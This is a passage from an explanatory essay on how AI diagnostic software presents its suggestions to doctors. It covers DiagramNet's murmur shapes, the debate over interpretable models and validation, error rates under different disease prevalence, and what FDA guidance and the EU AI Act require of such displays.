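A display can also show shapes. DiagramNet, a neural network by Lim and colleagues (not an LLM), diagnoses heart valve disease from one-second sound recordings. Medical students learn to recognise these diseases from the shape of a murmur, an abnormal heart sound, on a graph of loudness over time. In aortic stenosis, where a valve has narrowed, the murmur grows louder and then fades, forming a diamond on the graph. In mitral regurgitation, where a valve leaks, the loudness stays level.

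DiagramNet locates the murmur, adjusts each disease's shape to fit it as closely as possible, and calculates the remaining mismatch:

mismatch = (1/n) Σ [loudness(t) − shape(t)]²

where t runs over the n moments of the murmur. It compares the diseases using these mismatches and the phase of the heartbeat in which the murmur occurs. The phase matters because the shape for mitral stenosis is flexible enough to fit the murmurs of another disease, mitral valve prolapse. The display draws the chosen shape over the recording, and can also show how badly the other shapes fit.

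DiagramNet was right 96.8% of the time, compared with 86.0% for a basic network without the shapes, so in this case the more interpretable design was also more accurate. But the last step of the diagnosis combines the shape comparison with an initial guess the network made before fitting any shapes. Even if that guess decided the outcome, the display would still show a diagram of the chosen disease.

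Lim and colleagues report measures of "explanation faithfulness" that compare the predicted murmurs and shapes with the real ones. These don't measure how much the shapes influenced the final diagnosis. A developer could test that by disabling the initial guess and counting how many diagnoses change.

Seven medical students tried the display. They trusted the AI in 12 of 14 trials with the murmur diagrams, and in 5 of 13 with a heat map of sound frequencies. The trials included no wrong diagnoses, so they could not reveal over-reliance.

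### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for such designs in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). If a separate explanation matched a model perfectly, she argues, it could replace the model. Otherwise, it is wrong for some cases (one patient in ten, if it agrees with the model 90% of the time), and a user can't tell which.

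Rudin also disputes the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. One of her examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, using a few rules about age, sex and past offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret.

One reply is that her evidence on accuracy mainly concerns data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of offences. A doctor's note is free text, and a rule about night sweats won't match "wakes up with soaked sheets" unless something translates the phrase first. If an LLM does this, the system still relies on a black box, but the doctor can check the LLM's output against the note, which is easier than checking a claim about the model's internal reasoning.

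Another reply is that rules are readable only when there are few of them. Kim and Wang needed 154 lines for four disorders, and the two logic-program prototypes together cover only seven conditions. A doctor could not read all the rules of a general diagnostic system, but she could read the few that applied to her patient and would have to trust that others had checked the rest.

Rudin's argument is strongest for narrow tasks with written criteria, such as deciding whether a patient meets the definition of a mood disorder. It is less useful to a hospital that wants suggestions for any patient who comes in.

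### Showing evidence that the doctor can check

A justification gives reasons to believe a diagnosis, whereas an explanation has to identify what led the system to produce it. A doctor deciding whether to order a scan may need the justification more. The display could list the evidence for the invented patient without describing how the model arrived at its diagnosis.

| Evidence | Where to check it | Tuberculosis | Lymphoma |
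|---|---|---|---|
| Night sweats | Doctor's note | Fits | Fits |
| Weight loss | Doctor's note | Fits | Fits |
| Cough | Doctor's note | Fits | Can occur |
| Sputum test for tuberculosis | Not in the record | A positive result would support it | Does not test for it |
| Tissue sample from a swollen lymph node | Not in the record | Could reveal it | Could confirm it |

The doctor can see from this table that the recorded findings hardly distinguish the two diseases, which the 70% bar would not show. She can check every row without knowing anything about the LLM. The table can also stay correct when the developer changes the model, unlike a chart of the model's symptom weights.

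Each item still needs checking. A guideline passage should exist, support the statement shown and apply to this kind of patient, so the display should give the document's date or version and link to the passage. A justification can also go beyond the evidence. In an example from Lim and colleagues, a clinician attributes a murmur to a valve stiffened by calcium deposits. That is a sensible account of aortic stenosis, but a sound recording doesn't show calcium, and confirming it would take an ultrasound scan of the heart.

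When software collects evidence to support one diagnosis, that evidence will tend to make the diagnosis look good even when it is wrong. In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, written reasons made lay people more likely to follow wrong predictions. The software should therefore look for evidence against tuberculosis, and for other diseases that fit, as thoroughly as it looks for support. A heading such as "Evidence to check" would also be more accurate than "Why the system chose tuberculosis".

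### Showing a prediction and its error rates

The simplest display shows the system's suggestion and how often such suggestions have been right. Suppose a hospital tests the system on 1,000 patients, of whom 300 have tuberculosis. The system ranks tuberculosis first for 240 of those 300 and for 70 of the other 700. Its tuberculosis suggestions are therefore right in 240 of 310 cases, or 77%.

That figure applies only where tuberculosis is about as common as it was in the test. In a clinic where 50 of 1,000 patients have it, the same system would correctly suggest tuberculosis for 40 patients and wrongly for 95, so only 30% of its suggestions would be right. The display should show where the test took place and how many of the patients had the disease.

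Alex John London defends relying on such evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they use lithium to stabilise mood although it is still uncertain how it works. Medical theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, carefully testing a system's accuracy can matter more than explaining how it works.

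Critics can reply that an LLM is less stable than a drug. Aspirin's active ingredient stays the same, but a supplier can replace a model or edit its prompt overnight, and the hospital's test results may then no longer apply. This is a good reason to repeat the tests after every change. Critics can also reply that doctors need to judge individual cases, and a 77% success rate doesn't show which suggestions are wrong. This supports adding an explanation only if it helps doctors pick out the mistakes, and trials comparing explanations with predictions alone have given mixed results. London's argument requires proper validation, so it doesn't support displays whose developers have never compared their suggestions with confirmed diagnoses.

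In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam similarly argue that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient. For example, a heat map may highlight part of a lung, but the doctor has to guess whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia, the edge of the heart or some texture that no radiologist would consider. People tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used. The paper recommends thorough validation instead, and presents explanations mainly as tools for developers and auditors.

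This objection also applies to the radar chart. A long spoke for night sweats doesn't show whether the model linked them to infection, to lymphoma or to how often the phrase appears in textbook cases of tuberculosis. The objection is weaker for a logic program, because the rule specifies what the program does with the finding.

Defenders of explanations can reply that a deletion test would expose a shortcut that validation may miss, such as reliance on a clinic's letterhead. Ghassemi and colleagues can accept this, since auditors would be the ones using the explanation method. The two sides still disagree about whether doctors should see the result beside each patient's diagnosis.

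### What US guidance asks for

In the United States, the information shown beside a diagnosis can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. The current version of the agency's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), issued on 29 January, explains which software the law excludes. The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions for exclusion come from the law. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and make recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

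DiagramNet would probably count as a device however good its diagrams were, because it analyses signals from the heart. Software that advises patients is also a device, so the exclusion could not cover a platform like Kang and colleagues', which makes charts for patients. The hypothetical doctor's display might qualify, since the FDA's examples include software that lists possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. It would fail the fourth condition if she had to decide urgently, because she would have too little time to review anything. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not settled which decisions are "time critical".

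The guidance recommends several kinds of information for meeting the fourth condition. For the tuberculosis display, they might look like this.

| Recommended information | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended users and patients | Hospital doctors assessing adults with a cough |
| Required inputs | Symptoms, how long each has lasted, and test results |
| Method and data | An LLM, tested on 1,000 patients from one hospital |
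| Results of validation | 240 of 310 suggestions of tuberculosis were right |
| What is known and unknown about this patient | The record has no sputum test |

The radar chart provides none of this. The FDA adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the logic was applied to the patient, for example how the patient's data match the criteria in a guideline. A rule-based system like Kim and Wang's can show this, but an LLM can write a similar comparison without having used it to reach the diagnosis.

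Which displays satisfy the condition therefore depends largely on what "basis" means. If it means the medical grounds for a recommendation, a display of checkable evidence could be enough. If it includes the model's own computation, a developer would need rules that decide the diagnosis or an explanation that has passed tests. The guidance mentions sources, logic, data and validation, and allows other approaches. It says some developers may need usability testing, which examines whether people understand the display, but it does not call for a test of whether an explanation is faithful. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), the new version also relaxed earlier expectations about describing how the software works.

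Software that remains a device faces the FDA's usual oversight, which the agency is reconsidering for generative AI. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no policy changes. Innolitics lists the paper's ten kinds of test, including those for calibration, consistency over repeated runs and reworded inputs, and the risk that users rely too much on the device. None of them checks whether an explanation reflects what produced the output, although a developer who already compares repeated runs could add deletion tests fairly easily.

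### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new dates. Three articles of the Act are most directly relevant to explanations.

| Article | What it requires | When it applies |
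|---|---|---|
| 50 | Telling people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Since 2 August 2026 |
| 13 | Making a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret and use its output properly | From 2 August 2028 for medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III |
| 86 | Explaining to affected people, on request, the system's role in certain decisions and the main elements of the decision | Since 2 August 2026 on its wording, but only for uses listed in Annex III |

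Article 50 matters most for chatbots that talk to patients. A notice that the patient is talking to an AI system can satisfy the article without explaining a diagnosis.

Article 13, the provision most relevant to diagnostic charts, requires instructions that cover the system's accuracy and, where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. It doesn't prescribe a type of chart or a way to test one. Devices on the market before August 2028 will generally come under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The amending regulation also lets the European Commission limit particular duties where product safety law already gives equal protection, so the requirements for medical devices could still change.

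Article 86 would not cover the tuberculosis display if it is high-risk only as a medical device. It could cover emergency triage, which is on the Annex III list. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended Act, shows that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections include the rules that define high-risk systems but not Article 86, so the article's current effect is uncertain. Even where the article applies, a hospital might satisfy it by saying that the software suggested a priority and a nurse confirmed it after checking the patient's breathing, which describes the software's role in the decision but not the model's computation.

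As of December 2026, neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act explicitly requires a faithfulness test. A developer could meet the disclosure requirements by accurately describing the system's purpose, data and performance, and still display symptom weights that don't reflect how the model works.

### A label for the tuberculosis display

A designer who keeps the bar chart can at least label it accurately. Suppose its numbers come from 100 runs of the model, and the designer has replaced the radar chart with the results of the deletion tests. The label could read:

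> The software ran the AI model 100 times on this patient's note. The model named tuberculosis 70 times, viral infection 20 times and asthma 10 times. These are not the patient's chances of having each disease. When the software removed only the night sweats, only the weight loss or only the cough, the model still named tuberculosis about 70 times in 100. When it removed both the night sweats and the weight loss, the count fell to about 20. The software did not test the rest of the note. In a test of this model version on 1,000 patients at this hospital, 300 had tuberculosis. The model suggested tuberculosis for 310 patients, and 240 of them had it. It missed the other 60 patients who had the disease. For this patient, the model did not name lymphoma or lung cancer, which can cause the same symptoms. The record contains no sputum test or chest X-ray.
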